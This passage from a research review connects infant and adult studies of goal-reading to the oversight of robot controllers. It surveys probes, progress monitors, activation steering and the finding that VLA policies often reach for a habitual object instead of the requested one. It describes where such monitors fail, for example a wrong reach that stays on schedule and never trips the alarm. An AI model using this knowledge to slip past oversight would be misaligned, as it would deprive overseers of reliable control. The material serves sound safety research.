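When the evidence was ambiguous, the infants had no preference. When the actor had followed the toy, they looked longer if he took something else, and when he had kept to one place, they looked longer if he reached somewhere new. (The first group came to the laboratory and the others took part by video call, so only the times within a row are comparable.) In another experiment, the actor changed seats, so that even a reach to the old place followed a new path. The infants still looked longer at a reach to a new place, so they had learned the place, not just the movement. They drew no such conclusions from a hand that moved passively.

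Woo and colleagues conclude that young infants assume a reach has a goal but are open-minded about what kind. Older infants expect reaches to be for objects. Adults expect different goals for different actions, and usually assume that someone walking wants to get to a place.

These expectations work well for people, but they could easily mislead someone watching a robot arm that has learned to go to a place instead of an object. It would be more useful to start as the 3-month-olds did, without assuming either goal, and to be open to persuasion by a case in which the object has moved to a different place.

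### Being surprised and predicting

When an infant looks longer after a hand has arrived, it shows that the infant noticed something odd. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* calls looking time a post-hoc measure and finds that it can disagree with measures of where infants expect an action to go. An overseer who wants to stop an arm before it arrives needs a prediction of where it will go. Researchers measure such predictions by stopping the hand partway and using an eye tracker to record where the viewer looks next.

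An influential study from 2012 reported that 11-month-olds who saw this kind of film looked to the familiar object in its new place. In *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019) tried to repeat the finding in two laboratories. They ran five experiments with 144 infants aged 12 months, gradually changing the films to match the original more closely, and then tested 11-month-olds, 32-month-olds and adults. Infants did not predict the action from the object in any of the experiments.

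The adults' results are more surprising. After watching a hand take a ball five times, they saw the ball and a cube with their positions swapped. When the hand came in again and stopped just past the middle, the adults tended to look at the ball's old place, where the cube now stood. The 32-month-olds did the same, and the 11-month-olds looked either way. Adults did better with a cartoon pig that walked behind a screen on its way to a house or a wood. After those were swapped, they tended to look first at the path that now led to the house, where the pig had gone before.

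Adults know that people reach for objects, so their glances at the cube can't mean that they lack the idea of an object goal. A person may understand an action in terms of its object and still look first where the hand went last time. That would be a poor habit in someone who has to decide when to stop a robot. But nothing depended on the adults' predictions in this experiment, and the hand never finished the reach, so the result may not carry over to people who have a reason to predict carefully.

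### The cookie and the disk

In *Goal Representation in Human Anterior Intraparietal Sulcus* (2006), Hamilton and Grafton adapted Woodward's experiment for adults in a brain scanner. Twenty people watched short films of a hand taking one of two objects, such as a cookie or a computer disk. From one film to the next, the hand took either the same object or the other one, along either the same path or a new one, and all four combinations occurred equally often.

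The method relies on *repetition suppression*. Neurons usually respond less to something when it is repeated immediately, and a scanner can detect the drop through changes in blood oxygen. Suppose a brain area contains one group of neurons that responds to taking a cookie and another that responds to taking a disk. Two cookie films in a row will activate the same group twice, so the second response will be weaker. If a disk film comes next, the other group will respond and the signal will recover. If the response drops for a second cookie even when the cookie is now on the other side, the area is responding to the object. If it drops whenever the hand repeats its path, whatever the hand takes, the area is responding to the path.

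Activity in two spots in the left intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe, tracked the object. Only the result for the spot nearer the front remained significant after correction for the number of places the researchers had searched. Activity in two other areas, one towards the back of the brain and one near the premotor cortex, tracked the path, but neither result remained significant after such a correction. The study is therefore reasonable evidence for an area that tracks the object, but only weak evidence about which areas track the path.

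People grip different objects differently, so the area might have been responding to the grip. Hamilton and Grafton had paired objects of similar size and shape to avoid this, and they report that the grip changed at least as much between left and right reaches as between objects. It is harder to rule out that the area responds to the sight of a particular object in a hand, because the actress always ended up holding the object she wanted.

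The following year, Hamilton and Grafton moved up a level, from objects to outcomes, in *Action Outcomes Are Represented in Human Inferior Frontoparietal Cortex* (2007). Another twenty people watched films from twelve sets. In one set, a hand opened or closed a box, either by pushing the lid with a finger or by pulling it with finger and thumb. When an outcome was repeated, the response was weaker in the right inferior parietal lobule, near the side of the brain, and in the right inferior frontal gyrus, further forward. Both results survived correction across the whole brain, the frontal one very narrowly. No area showed an effect of repeated movements that survived the same correction.

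Responses to objects were mainly on the left side of the brain and responses to outcomes mainly on the right, and Hamilton and Grafton suggest that the two may belong to different levels of a hierarchy. But the two results come from separate studies with different participants and different films, so the comparison between the sides is less secure than either result alone.

### What the object gives away

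For a long time, the leading explanation of how people understand actions relied on *mirror neurons*, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees someone else perform it. On this view, people recognise the goal of an action by matching the movements they see to movements they could make themselves. In *Understanding the Goals of Everyday Instrumental Actions Is Primarily Linked to Object*, Nicholson, Roser and Bach (2017) doubt that movements are the main clue. Posting a letter and putting a bank card into a cash machine take almost the same movement, but observers can tell them apart at once because they know what letterboxes and cash machines are for.

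Nicholson and colleagues tested this by showing 48 films of everyday actions and changing only what viewers had to look for. In one task, people pressed a button when two films in a row showed the same hand movement, such as screwing in a light bulb and screwing the lid on a jar. In another, they looked for the same kind of object, such as a spoon used to stir coffee and a spoon used to sprinkle sugar. In the goal task, they looked for the same goal, such as lighting a room by pressing a switch or opening the blinds.

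Looking for goals activated several of the same brain areas as looking for objects, mostly in the left temporal and frontal lobes, but shared no detectable activity with looking for movements. The areas involved in movement became more active when viewers found the goal unclear or had little experience of the action. Nicholson and colleagues infer that people first guess the goal from the object and turn to the details of the movement when that guess isn't good enough.

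The study had only 14 usable participants, and a small study can easily miss an overlap that exists. The actions were also familiar and reached their immediate goal within three seconds, and knowing what an object is for should help most with actions like these. An observer can infer less about someone's goal from a mug than from a cash machine, since people drink from mugs, wash them and keep pens in them.

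### The scalpel

An observer may know which object someone is reaching for without knowing why. The philosopher Pierre Jacob and the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod made this objection to mirror-neuron theories in 2005. In their example, Dr Jekyll, a surgeon, picks up a scalpel to cure an anaesthetised patient. As Mr Hyde, he picks up the same scalpel and makes the same cuts in a victim who is awake, because he enjoys the victim's pain. The object goal, the reach target and the hand path are the same in both cases, so an observer who reads only those three levels can't tell whether he means to cure or to hurt. Anscombe's man at the pump presents the same difficulty.

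One purpose can also lead to many movements, as with the switch and the blinds, so two people who move quite differently may want the same thing. If purposes and movements don't match one to one, no table of movements, however detailed, can list the purpose of each.

Hamilton and Grafton took their 2007 results as evidence against part of this objection. Jacob and Jeannerod had argued that mirror areas register only how someone moves. But in the 2007 results, those areas responded to outcomes, such as an open box or a lit lamp, regardless of which movement had produced them. Hamilton and Grafton argue that such outcomes count as the kind of intention Jacob and Jeannerod had said was missing.

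This is only a partial answer, because the viewers could see the outcome, an open box. Someone watching Jekyll and Hyde has to tell them apart before the scalpel cuts, and even afterwards the cut may look the same. The best clues are in the surroundings, such as whether the patient is asleep and whether anyone has agreed to an operation.

Even in infancy, purposes seem to be harder to read than objects. If a person opens a box and takes out a toy, an adult sees that she opened the box to get the toy. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) reports that infants can't make this connection until late in their first year, several months after they start to expect a hand to return to the same toy.

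### Whether a grasp shows its purpose

Caterina Ansuini, Cristina Becchio, Andrea Cavallo and colleagues have questioned the scalpel case's assumption that the two movements would be identical. In 2006 Ansuini and colleagues reported that people shape their hand differently around an object depending on what they are about to do with it. Cavallo and colleagues later showed people films of a hand reaching for a bottle, either to drink from it or to pour, that ended when the fingers touched the bottle. Viewers could tell the two apart better than chance, and more easily when the reach showed more of the features that distinguished drinking from pouring.

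So the hand path can carry some information about purpose before the outcome is visible. But the viewers knew there were only two possibilities. Someone who sees a stranger pick up a bottle may have to consider that the stranger wants to recycle it, hide it or throw it. Drinking and pouring also require different hand movements after the grasp, and a person can prepare for these while reaching. Jekyll and Hyde go on to make the same cuts, so they have no such difference to prepare for. Any difference between their movements would have to come from something like tension or haste, which can also have other causes.

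Hamilton and Grafton thought it unlikely that small differences of this kind explained their own results, though a hand about to open a box might move differently from one about to close it. If the brain areas had been responding to such subtle differences, they should have responded at least as clearly to the much larger difference between pushing and pulling, but they didn't.

### Weighing one goal against another

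Bayesian accounts of goal reading bring these clues together. In 2009 the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people understand actions by running planning in reverse. A planner starts with a goal and works out a path. An observer asks, of each possible goal, how likely someone with that goal would be to take the path in question, and also how likely the goal was to begin with:

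*P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)*

The left side is the probability of the goal after the observer has seen the path. *P(goal)* is the *prior*, its probability before the observer saw anything. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates the right side for every goal and then scales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the mug is on the left of the table, the bottle is on the right, and the hand starts moving slightly to the right. People move this way in 40% of their reaches for the bottle and 10% of their reaches for the mug, perhaps because they sometimes steer around something. If both goals were equally likely at first, the bottle's score is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and the mug's is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The probability that the person is reaching for the bottle is then 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.8.

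Only the ratio between the 40% and the 10% matters, so any path that is four times likelier for the bottle gives the same answer. The prior can still outweigh this evidence. If someone has just said "take the mug", the observer might start with a 0.9 probability for the mug. The bottle then scores 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 and the mug 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the probability of the bottle is about 0.31. An observer who has heard the instruction will keep believing for longer that the mug is the goal, which is sensible if the robot usually obeys but dangerous if it doesn't.

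Baker and colleagues compared a model of this kind with people who watched a figure move through a simple maze and judged which of several goals it was heading for. The model's answers were close to theirs.

To judge how likely a path is for a given goal, the observer has to assume something about how people choose paths, usually that they avoid needless effort. Infants seem to assume this too. In another task by Stojnić and colleagues, a shape went around obstacles to reach an object. Once the obstacles no longer blocked the way, 11-month-olds looked longer if the shape still took the long way round. Liu (2021) describes how effort affects what an observer can conclude. If someone takes an apple instead of fetching a banana from the far side of the room, they may like bananas but not enough to cross the room, or they may like both equally and have taken the easier one.

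The formula also explains why the earlier cases were hard. Jekyll and Hyde make the same movements, so the path is equally likely for either purpose, and seeing it doesn't change what the observer already believed. A grasp that is 1.5 times as likely before pouring as before drinking raises the probability of pouring only from 0.5 to 0.6. In Woodward's experiment, "the bear" and "the place on the left" predict the same reaches until the toys change places, so until then only the prior can favour the bear. The 3-month-olds in the experiments by Woo and colleagues behaved as if they had no such prior and learned from the evidence that distinguished the two goals.

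Training can leave an artificial agent's goal undetermined in the same way. An object swap is useful because it makes one path much more likely under one goal than under the other. The calculation also assumes that the actor is simply trying to reach the goal, and a feint is meant to exploit that assumption.

A more basic limit is that the observer can compare only the goals they have thought of. Suppose an observer considers "the mug" and "the bottle" but never "the place where the mug used to be". If the bottle now stands in that place and the robot's hand goes there, the formula will make the observer more and more confident that the robot's goal is the bottle.

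## Where in a robot's controller can each level be read?

Someone watching a person reach can infer the goal only from the movement and its surroundings, but an overseer of a robot can also inspect what the controller produces between the instruction and the motors. In current VLAs, this includes written text, activity inside the network and planned movements. The earlier outputs tend to identify the object, while the later ones tend to specify the place or the path. Reading the later outputs leaves less time to intervene.

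### From an instruction to the motors

Suppose someone tells a robot running π0.5 to clear a table. As Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) explain in *π0.5*, the model takes in the instruction, the robot's joint positions and images from its four cameras, and writes a *subtask* in plain words, such as "pick up the mug". It then runs again with the subtask in place of the instruction, and its action expert refines random numbers in ten steps into a series of target poses. The robot sends these targets 50 times a second to simple feedback controllers, which push each joint towards its target. The system has no separate path planner or collision detector.

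In symbols, the two steps are:

*P(subtask, movements | view, instruction) = P(subtask | view, instruction) × P(movements | view, subtask)*

Here "view" stands for the camera images and joint positions. The last term leaves out the instruction, so the instruction can affect the movements only through the subtask. The instruction "clear the table" gives the purpose, and the subtask "pick up the mug" gives the object goal. This helps an overseer because, if the model writes "pick up the knife" instead, a monitor can stop the robot before the arm moves. The model also writes subtasks less often than it produces movements, as does the later model in *π∗0.6* (2025).

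But the last term does include the view, so an action expert that always went for whatever was on the left, regardless of the subtask, would also satisfy the formula.

*GR00T N1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model for humanoid robots that produces no written subtask. A vision-language network processes the images and the instruction ten times a second. A separate action generator uses the activity of that network's twelfth layer to produce a chunk of 16 movements. NVIDIA's researchers chose a middle layer because it was faster than the last one and the robots succeeded more often. An overseer who wants to know the object goal must either trust the instruction or examine the network's activity.

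The chunk itself contains no reference to a mug. If it consists of joint angles, an overseer can calculate the hand's path from the arm's geometry, at least for the period the chunk covers.

### Points, boxes and goal images

Some controllers produce other intermediate results. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) lists language plans, program code, points and boxes on the camera image, paths, predicted images or videos of the goal, and internal codes. A box around the mug is especially useful because it shows which object the controller has picked out and roughly where it is. During training, π0.5 learns to predict such boxes before it predicts subtasks. A predicted goal image might show the gripper closed around the mug, which gives the intended result but not the reason for it.

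How much such a result determines what the robot does depends on which component receives it. If a conventional motion planner receives a point and calculates a path there, the hand will go to that point unless something blocks it. A neural network that receives a box together with the whole image may learn to ignore the box. In *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) review 105 papers on language in embodied agents and warn that a readable intermediate result can be wrong or go unused. In 97 of the papers, researchers tested how behaviour changed when they altered the language content or its link to the rest of the system. In 76, they checked the content against the scene or some other physical constraint.

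| What the overseer reads | Level it names | How early it is available | Are later stages bound by it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Requested purpose or object goal | Before the robot starts | No |
| Written subtask | Usually the object goal | Before the next chunk | Partly: it replaces the instruction, but the action expert also sees the images |
| Point or box on the image | A place, and with a box usually the object too | Before the movement, if the controller produces one | Yes if a planner must go there; otherwise uncertain |
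| Predicted goal image | Intended result, often with object and place | Before the movement, if the controller produces one | Uncertain if a network interprets it |
| Internal activity | Any level that a probe can recover | While the network computes the chunk | Only a test that changes the activity can tell |
| Next chunk of movements | Hand path, and the reach target if the chunk extends that far | Just before the arm moves | Yes, until a new chunk replaces it or something disturbs the arm |

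### Probing the activity inside

The activity in one layer of a network is a long list of numbers, and none of them comes with a label such as "mug". A *linear probe* combines them into an estimate of something the researchers want to know:

*estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b*

The *z*s are the activities and the *w*s are weights. Researchers record the activities in many situations where they know the correct value, such as how far to the left the mug is. They choose the weights and the constant *b* that bring the estimates closest to the correct values, then test the probe in new situations. To estimate a position in space, they need three such formulas, one for each direction.

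*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports probes of this kind on MolmoBot, a VLA trained in simulation. The researchers moved the arm and the target object around simulated houses and tested the probes in houses they had not used for fitting. In the vision-language part of the network, the probes accounted for 92% of the variation in the hand's position and 75% of the variation in the target's. The typical error in each direction was smaller than the width of the gripper.

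The hand's position was readable from the first layer, but the target's position became readable only between layers 12 and 21, mainly in the activity associated with the instruction's words, and from layer 18 in the action generator. A probe fitted to the positions of all visible objects did not follow the target when it moved, so the network seems to compute the named object's position specifically. In the earlier formula, *f* represents this computation.

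The probe recovers where the target object is, which may not be where the robot is sending its hand. A robot that reaches for a remembered place could still encode the mug's real position accurately in its network. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues found that the object goal could be decoded from π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 even though the words of the instruction contributed relatively little to the movements.

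A probe can also stop working partway through a reach. MolmoBot represents distances below 15 cm and distances from 15 to 70 cm almost entirely separately. The output of a probe fitted to the longer distances stops changing once the gripper is within 15 cm, which is when an overseer might want to know whether it is about to close on something.

Even a probe that is accurate in new scenes may be detecting something other than what the researchers intended. In normal runs, the gripper touches the object at about the same stage each time, so a contact probe could score well by tracking task progress. MolmoBot's contact probe was right 91.3% of the time. To test whether timing explained this, the researchers moved the simulated object into the gripper too early or removed it mid-grasp. The probe still performed well above chance.

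A probe for the stage of the task did less well in a comparable test. When the researchers froze the arm during a reach, the probe's output shifted from "reach" towards "grasp", and the share of planned steps with a closed gripper also rose by 43 percentage points. The probe had found something relevant to the robot's behaviour, but the network seems to infer the stage partly from whether the arm is moving.

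### An object or a set of coordinates

Another useful check is to fit the same probe to an untrained network. Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) did this in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, an early study of simulated agents moving through rooms. Some agents received an object goal, such as finding a bowl, and had to work out where to go. Others received the distance and direction to a point, which is equivalent to a reach target.

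The researchers moved all the agents along the same human-chosen routes and read their activity with decision trees instead of linear probes. They recovered the target's distance and visibility better from the more successful of the two trained object-seeking agents than from the untrained versions. From the agents with coordinates, they recovered the target's distance and direction whether or not the network had been trained, because the input already contained both. When they replaced that input with noise, they could no longer recover either.

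They then disabled selected units by holding them at their average activity, so the units could no longer carry information. In the object-seeking agent, disabling the 10 units that best indicated whether the target was visible made its routes much less efficient and did more harm than disabling 50 random units. In an agent with coordinates, disabling six units that carried the distance to the target drastically reduced performance. Both agents therefore used the decoded information to control their behavior.

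An overseer can read the destination of an agent given coordinates before it moves, but no probe can reveal which object someone wanted there, because the agent never received that information. With an object-seeking agent, the overseer knows the object at once but may not learn its location until the agent finds it. Finding an object is also harder than reaching coordinates. The best agent given coordinates reached its destination in 92.5% of runs, compared with 45.8% for the best object-seeking agent.

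### How far along the robot is

In October 2026, researchers turned a linear probe into a working monitor for π0.5. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, fitted the probe to successful runs only, with the share of the run still to come as the answer. The monitor compares the probe's estimate with what a clock would predict:

*lag = estimated share remaining − (1 − time elapsed / average length of a successful run)*

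If successful runs take 20 seconds on average, half the task should remain after 10 seconds. If the probe estimates at that point that 0.8 of the task remains, the lag is 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm once the lag passes a chosen threshold.

In 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, a randomly chosen failed run had a larger maximum lag than a randomly chosen successful run about 91% of the time. The best competing monitor reached 93%, but it had also learned from failed runs. The probe adds almost no delay, because it reads activity that π0.5 computes anyway. But its warnings often come late. With a threshold that gave false alarms in 5% of successful runs, it had caught 19% of the failures by halfway through the run and 64% by the end.

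On a real arm, the monitor did well on most of six tasks but scored 0.26 when the robot poured coffee beans, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans may change the image too little to affect the activity much. That doesn't explain why the score for pouring beans rose to 0.84 when they fitted the probe only to other tasks. Each task had only 20 test runs, so chance may have contributed.

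A probe can estimate that a reach is half finished without identifying the mug or its location, so progress is not one of the levels in the mug example. A robot that smoothly fetched the bottle instead could stay on schedule and never trigger the alarm.

### Changing the activity to test for control

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's activity controls the robot's behaviour. They looked for units in two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0-FAST, whose output favoured particular words, such as "fast", "slow" or "up", and held groups of these units at a fixed strength while the model ran. In simulation, the "fast" groups made the hand move about 28% further on average than the "slow" groups.

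With a real arm, changing the "low" group of units produced the lowest paths as the robot carried a toy penguin to a basket. In another task, changing the "slow" group produced the slowest movements, but the researchers only recorded these while the arm carried out the unaltered movements. The "high" and "fast" groups had little effect. Randomly chosen units also had little effect, so the "low" and "slow" results were probably not just a side effect of disturbing the network. Adding a group's word to the instruction worked less well than changing its units.

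This is good evidence that activity associated with a word can control the height and planned speed of a movement, but both are properties of the hand's path. Häon and colleagues did not use the method to make a robot take a different object. In every layer of both models, they also found units that favoured movements, though these were most common in the last layer, so there is no clear boundary after which the network processes only movement.

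Changing a controller's internal activity can have the opposite of the intended effect. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that when MolmoBot's internal representation of its wrist angle was changed, the robot turned its wrist the other way, by about a third of a degree for each degree of change, as if correcting an error in its present position. Changes worked out backwards from the gripper command did open or close the gripper as intended. The effect also depended on the layer. At layer 28 of the vision-language part, a probe could still recover the gripper command, but changing the activity there flipped the gripper no more often than a control change did.

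Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, instead used activation patching to find where the instruction affects movement. They ran a model with an altered instruction, replaced one layer's activity with its activity under the original instruction, and measured how much closer this brought the planned movements to a human demonstration. In GR00T N1.7, the instruction had most of its effect in the early layers where the action generator takes in information from the vision-language network. In π0.5, the effect was spread over the earliest layers of the action expert and some later ones.

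Reversing a direction, for example from "the left plate" to "the right plate", affected both models strongly. Replacing the named object with one that wasn't in the scene had a comparatively small effect. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction changed the movements greatly but left the overall pattern of activity almost the same. A monitor that flags large changes in activity could therefore miss a change that sends the hand to the other side of the table. These tests show where words influence movement, but not whether the model interprets them correctly.

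Designers can also train a network to rely on a goal that an overseer could read. *Act with Intent* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2026) trained the action generators of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 to form an internal state representing what the next stretch of behaviour should achieve. In about half of the training updates, the later layers could get information about the scene and the instruction only through this state. Success rates on one set of simulated tasks rose from 64.3% to 84.7% for GR00T N1.7 and from 52.3% to 58.8% for π0.5. But when the robot is in use, the later layers have direct access to the scene and the instruction again, so they can bypass the state. Lee and colleagues also remove the component that relates the state to the descriptions used in training, though an overseer would probably want to keep it.

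### Safety limits below both levels

Industrial safety rules mostly work at a lower level than any of these readings. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, last revised in 2025, deals with hazards from the robot's motion, chiefly by limiting where the robot may move, how fast and with how much force. Engineers can enforce these limits without knowing the robot's goal, which is useful when a controller like π0.5 has no collision detection of its own. But the limits don't stop a robot from taking the wrong mug if it moves slowly and gently within its permitted area.

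## How can the robot reach for the wrong thing when its object goal seems right?

A robot may pick up the ketchup while a probe of its network indicates that its goal is the milk. The network may represent the milk as the goal while the familiar scene or a remembered place controls the arm. Or the probe may have recovered only the word "milk" from the instruction, and the robot never had the right goal. Experiments from 2026 partly support both explanations. People also sometimes act against an instruction they remember, though for somewhat different reasons.

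### Asking for the milk and getting the ketchup

Jiang and colleagues gave four robot policies new instructions in familiar scenes. Two of the policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, are VLAs. The other two, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, are *world-action models*, which also learn to predict how the scene will look as the robot acts. During training, each simulated scene had six groceries and always came with the same request, such as to put the ketchup in the basket. The researchers then asked for one of the other five groceries, such as the milk, which the robot had learned to fetch in a different scene. They ran similar tests with the two VLAs on real robots.

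| Policy | Went for the newly named object | Finished the task with it | Went for the old object | Finished the task with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM, simulated | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulated | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, real | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
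| GR00T N1.7, real | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

The robots rarely fumbled. In most trials they picked up the old object and put it in the basket. Learning to predict future images didn't seem to help, since the two world-action models did about as badly as GR00T N1.7.

The failure is not limited to groceries. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote fifty new instructions for familiar simulated scenes, including some with two steps and some with objects the robot had not seen in training. π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of runs and the usual one in 65.6%. OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA, touched the requested object in 4.7% and the usual one in 83.6%. In a test with a real arm, Fang and colleagues set out three identical white cups and gave π0.5 twenty demonstrations of taking the middle cup, but only one each for the left and right cups. π0.5 later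 touched the correct cup in 20% of trials when asked for the left one and 30% when asked for the right.

A robot can also take the wrong object for reasons other than habit. In *InstructMove* (2026), π0.5 had to pick out the named object from similar ones. It failed 18 times, and in 15 of those cases it lifted something that shared an obvious feature with the right object, such as a yellow bottle of lotion instead of a yellow lemon. The colour evidently influenced that choice, but the kind of object didn't influence it enough.

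### What the words still do

These policies can use language, but they often succeed without it when the scene identifies the task. Fang and colleagues tested this by leaving out the instruction. On the original LIBERO tasks, π0.5 still succeeded in 51.7% of runs, compared with 96.9% with the instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 69.1%. But one of the four sets of tasks uses the same scene throughout, so the robot can't tell from its cameras what to do. On that set, both models succeeded only about 10% of the time without an instruction.

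Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found a similar pattern across five VLAs, although the size of the effect varied a lot. When they told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task anyway in 97% of 30 runs.

SmolVLA, one of Zhang and colleagues' models, failed all 500 grocery runs when it had no instruction. But they found that when the instruction names a different object, SmolVLA still goes to where the scene's usual target stood. It seems to need an instruction to act, but hardly uses it to choose where to go. So a model's lower success rate without instructions is poor evidence that it uses them to choose the object.

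The same caution applies to a test in which Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence. π0.5's success rate fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on the grocery tasks, and from 98.0% to 11.7% on the tasks that share a scene. When they replaced only the nouns, π0.5 still succeeded in 96.6% of runs on the grocery tasks. But some of those instructions probably still named the object to fetch, because the word list they used to find nouns includes "basket" but not "milk" or "ketchup".

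Jiang and colleagues also looked at the policies' planned movements partway through their calculations, changing only the words and keeping the images and random starting numbers the same. Naming another object in the scene generally changed the planned movements more than naming an absent object did, and a random sentence changed them most. Wulff and Cangelosi found that naming an absent object had a small effect, which in GR00T N1.7 was about the same as the estimated effect of using a synonym for the correct object. But neither test shows whether asking for the milk moved the hand closer to the milk.

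Fang and colleagues describe the conflict between scene and instruction with a version of Bayes' rule, the same rule that describes how an observer weighs goals:

*P(action | view, instruction) ∝ P(action | view) × P(instruction | action, view)*

The first term on the right is what the robot would tend to do if it had only the view. The second is how well the instruction fits each action. Suppose training has left the robot with a 95% tendency to take the ketchup in this scene and a 5% tendency to take the milk. The robot becomes more likely to take the milk only if the instruction "take the milk" fits that action more than 19 times as well as it fits taking the ketchup. Fang and colleagues offer this as a way to think about the failure and don't show that the network performs the calculation.

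They did test one of its implications by removing the usual object from some of their scenes. Across three VLAs, contact with the requested object rose on average from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success rose from 20% to 40%. The robots evidently could carry out many of the requests they had failed when the usual object was present.

### Did the probe find a goal or only a word?

Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the requested object from the internal activity of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. For each combination of scene and request, they averaged the network's activity over the words of the instruction. On combinations not used in training, the probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, in both simulated and real scenes. The researchers conclude that the network retains the identity of the requested object even though the robot usually takes another.

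This conclusion is correct, but the probe's task was easy. Every instruction had the form "pick up the … and place it in the basket", so a request for milk used the same words in every scene. A probe that reads the activity at those words could succeed just by detecting "milk". The probes were also nearly perfect on earlier versions of the models that had not yet learned these tasks, as one would expect if they were detecting a word.

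The robots' behaviour is stronger evidence against reading the result as a goal. The probe identified the newly requested object almost every time, although π0.5 reached for that object in only 13% of the simulated trials. If the probe had found the state that selects the object, it should have indicated the ketchup in most trials, because that is what the robot reached for. Jiang and colleagues say that the probe's accuracy doesn't establish that the policy uses the information or has connected the name with the right object in the image. An overseer would gain very little from such a probe, since it mostly repeats the instruction the overseer already has.

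Better tests could show whether a probe detects the robot's goal or only the words in the instruction. Researchers could ask for the same object in different words, such as "the milk", "the white carton" and "the thing beside the butter". A state that represents the goal should be similar for all three, and a probe fitted to one description should work for the others. Researchers could also put two mugs on the table and ask for "the mug" each time. The word doesn't indicate which mug the robot will take, so a probe that predicts the choice must be using other information.

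A harder test would compare runs with the same scene and instruction but different outcomes. If π0.5 sometimes takes the milk and sometimes the ketchup after the same request, a probe for its goal should distinguish these runs before the hand moves. The monkey recordings by Tian and colleagues passed a similar test with ambiguous shapes.

To test whether the state also controls the arm, researchers would have to move the milk from its usual place, change the state, and see whether the hand goes to the milk. If they didn't move the milk, the changed state might only be sending the hand to the place where the milk usually stands.

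The MolmoBot probes read the object's position, which no word in the instruction specifies, but they don't show that this position controls where the arm goes.

### Two routes from a word to the arm

To investigate why the requested object's name so rarely determines what the robot takes, even when the network contains that name, Jiang and colleagues examined *attention*, the mechanism by which one part of a network takes in information from another. They measured how much of what the action generator took in came from the instruction and how much came from the images and the robot's own state. In π0.5, the instruction's share was 26–28% on LIBERO, about 10% on the real robot and 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. In GR00T N1.7, it ranged from about 12% to 23%.

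However, a small share can still be decisive. The results of Jiang and colleagues suggest that the share is a poor guide to the instruction's influence. Random sentences cut π0.5's success by about a third on both the simpler version of RoboTwin 2.0 and the grocery tasks, although the instruction's share was some 15 times larger on the grocery tasks.

Jiang and colleagues also give an example in which they changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the name of the requested object stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot took it. By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues moved an object, π0.5's attention from its name usually followed it to the new place. Averaged over nine objects, that attention was 6.4 times as strong there as in the image as a whole. But for BBQ sauce, attention showed little preference for the right object. The failure in Jiang and colleagues'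 example may therefore be specific to BBQ sauce rather than typical of π0.5.

Zhang and colleagues then tested which information π0.5 uses. The instruction can influence its movements by two routes. It can affect how the network processes the images, or the action generator can take in the words directly. They blocked one route at a time after an object swap. π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs with both routes open, in none with the image route blocked, and in 64 with the direct route blocked.

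So π0.5 does locate the object and use its location, but the direct route often sends the arm to where the object stood in training. In the earlier formula, the image route corresponds to *f*, while the direct route repeats an answer from training. That answer causes no error as long as nothing has moved. With the direct route blocked and the objects in their original places, π0.5 still reached the right object in 199 of 200 runs.

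This is the best evidence so far that a robot can have the right object goal and still reach for the wrong thing. Blocking a route gives the network no new information about where the object is, yet it more than doubled the number of correct reaches. About two thirds of the runs still failed, however, and the test covered only five tasks. In π0, an earlier model from the same family, blocking either route produced no reaches to the moved object. Its attention didn't follow moved objects either, so π0 may fail to find them.

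Zhang and colleagues turned the test into a correction that needs no further training. Let *v* be the movement the network would normally generate, *v₁* the part that depends on the image route and *v₂* the part that depends on the direct route. The corrected movement is:

*v + 5v₁ − v₂*

With the groceries swapped, this correction raised the share of runs in which π0.5 reached the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and its success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. Its success rate on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The correction did not help with the BBQ sauce, as one would expect if π0.5 had never located it.

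Fang and colleagues had earlier proposed strengthening the effect of the whole instruction. They calculate the robot's action with and without the instruction and exaggerate the difference:

*action without instruction + 1.5 × (action with instruction − action without instruction)*

In the original tests, exaggerating the instruction raised π0.5's contact with the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5%. But when Zhang and colleagues tried the method after an object swap, correct reaches for the alphabet soup fell from 21 to 5 in 50 runs. Most of the reaches went to the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place. The method had made the robot respond more strongly to the word, but it had also strengthened the robot's tendency to reach for the remembered place.

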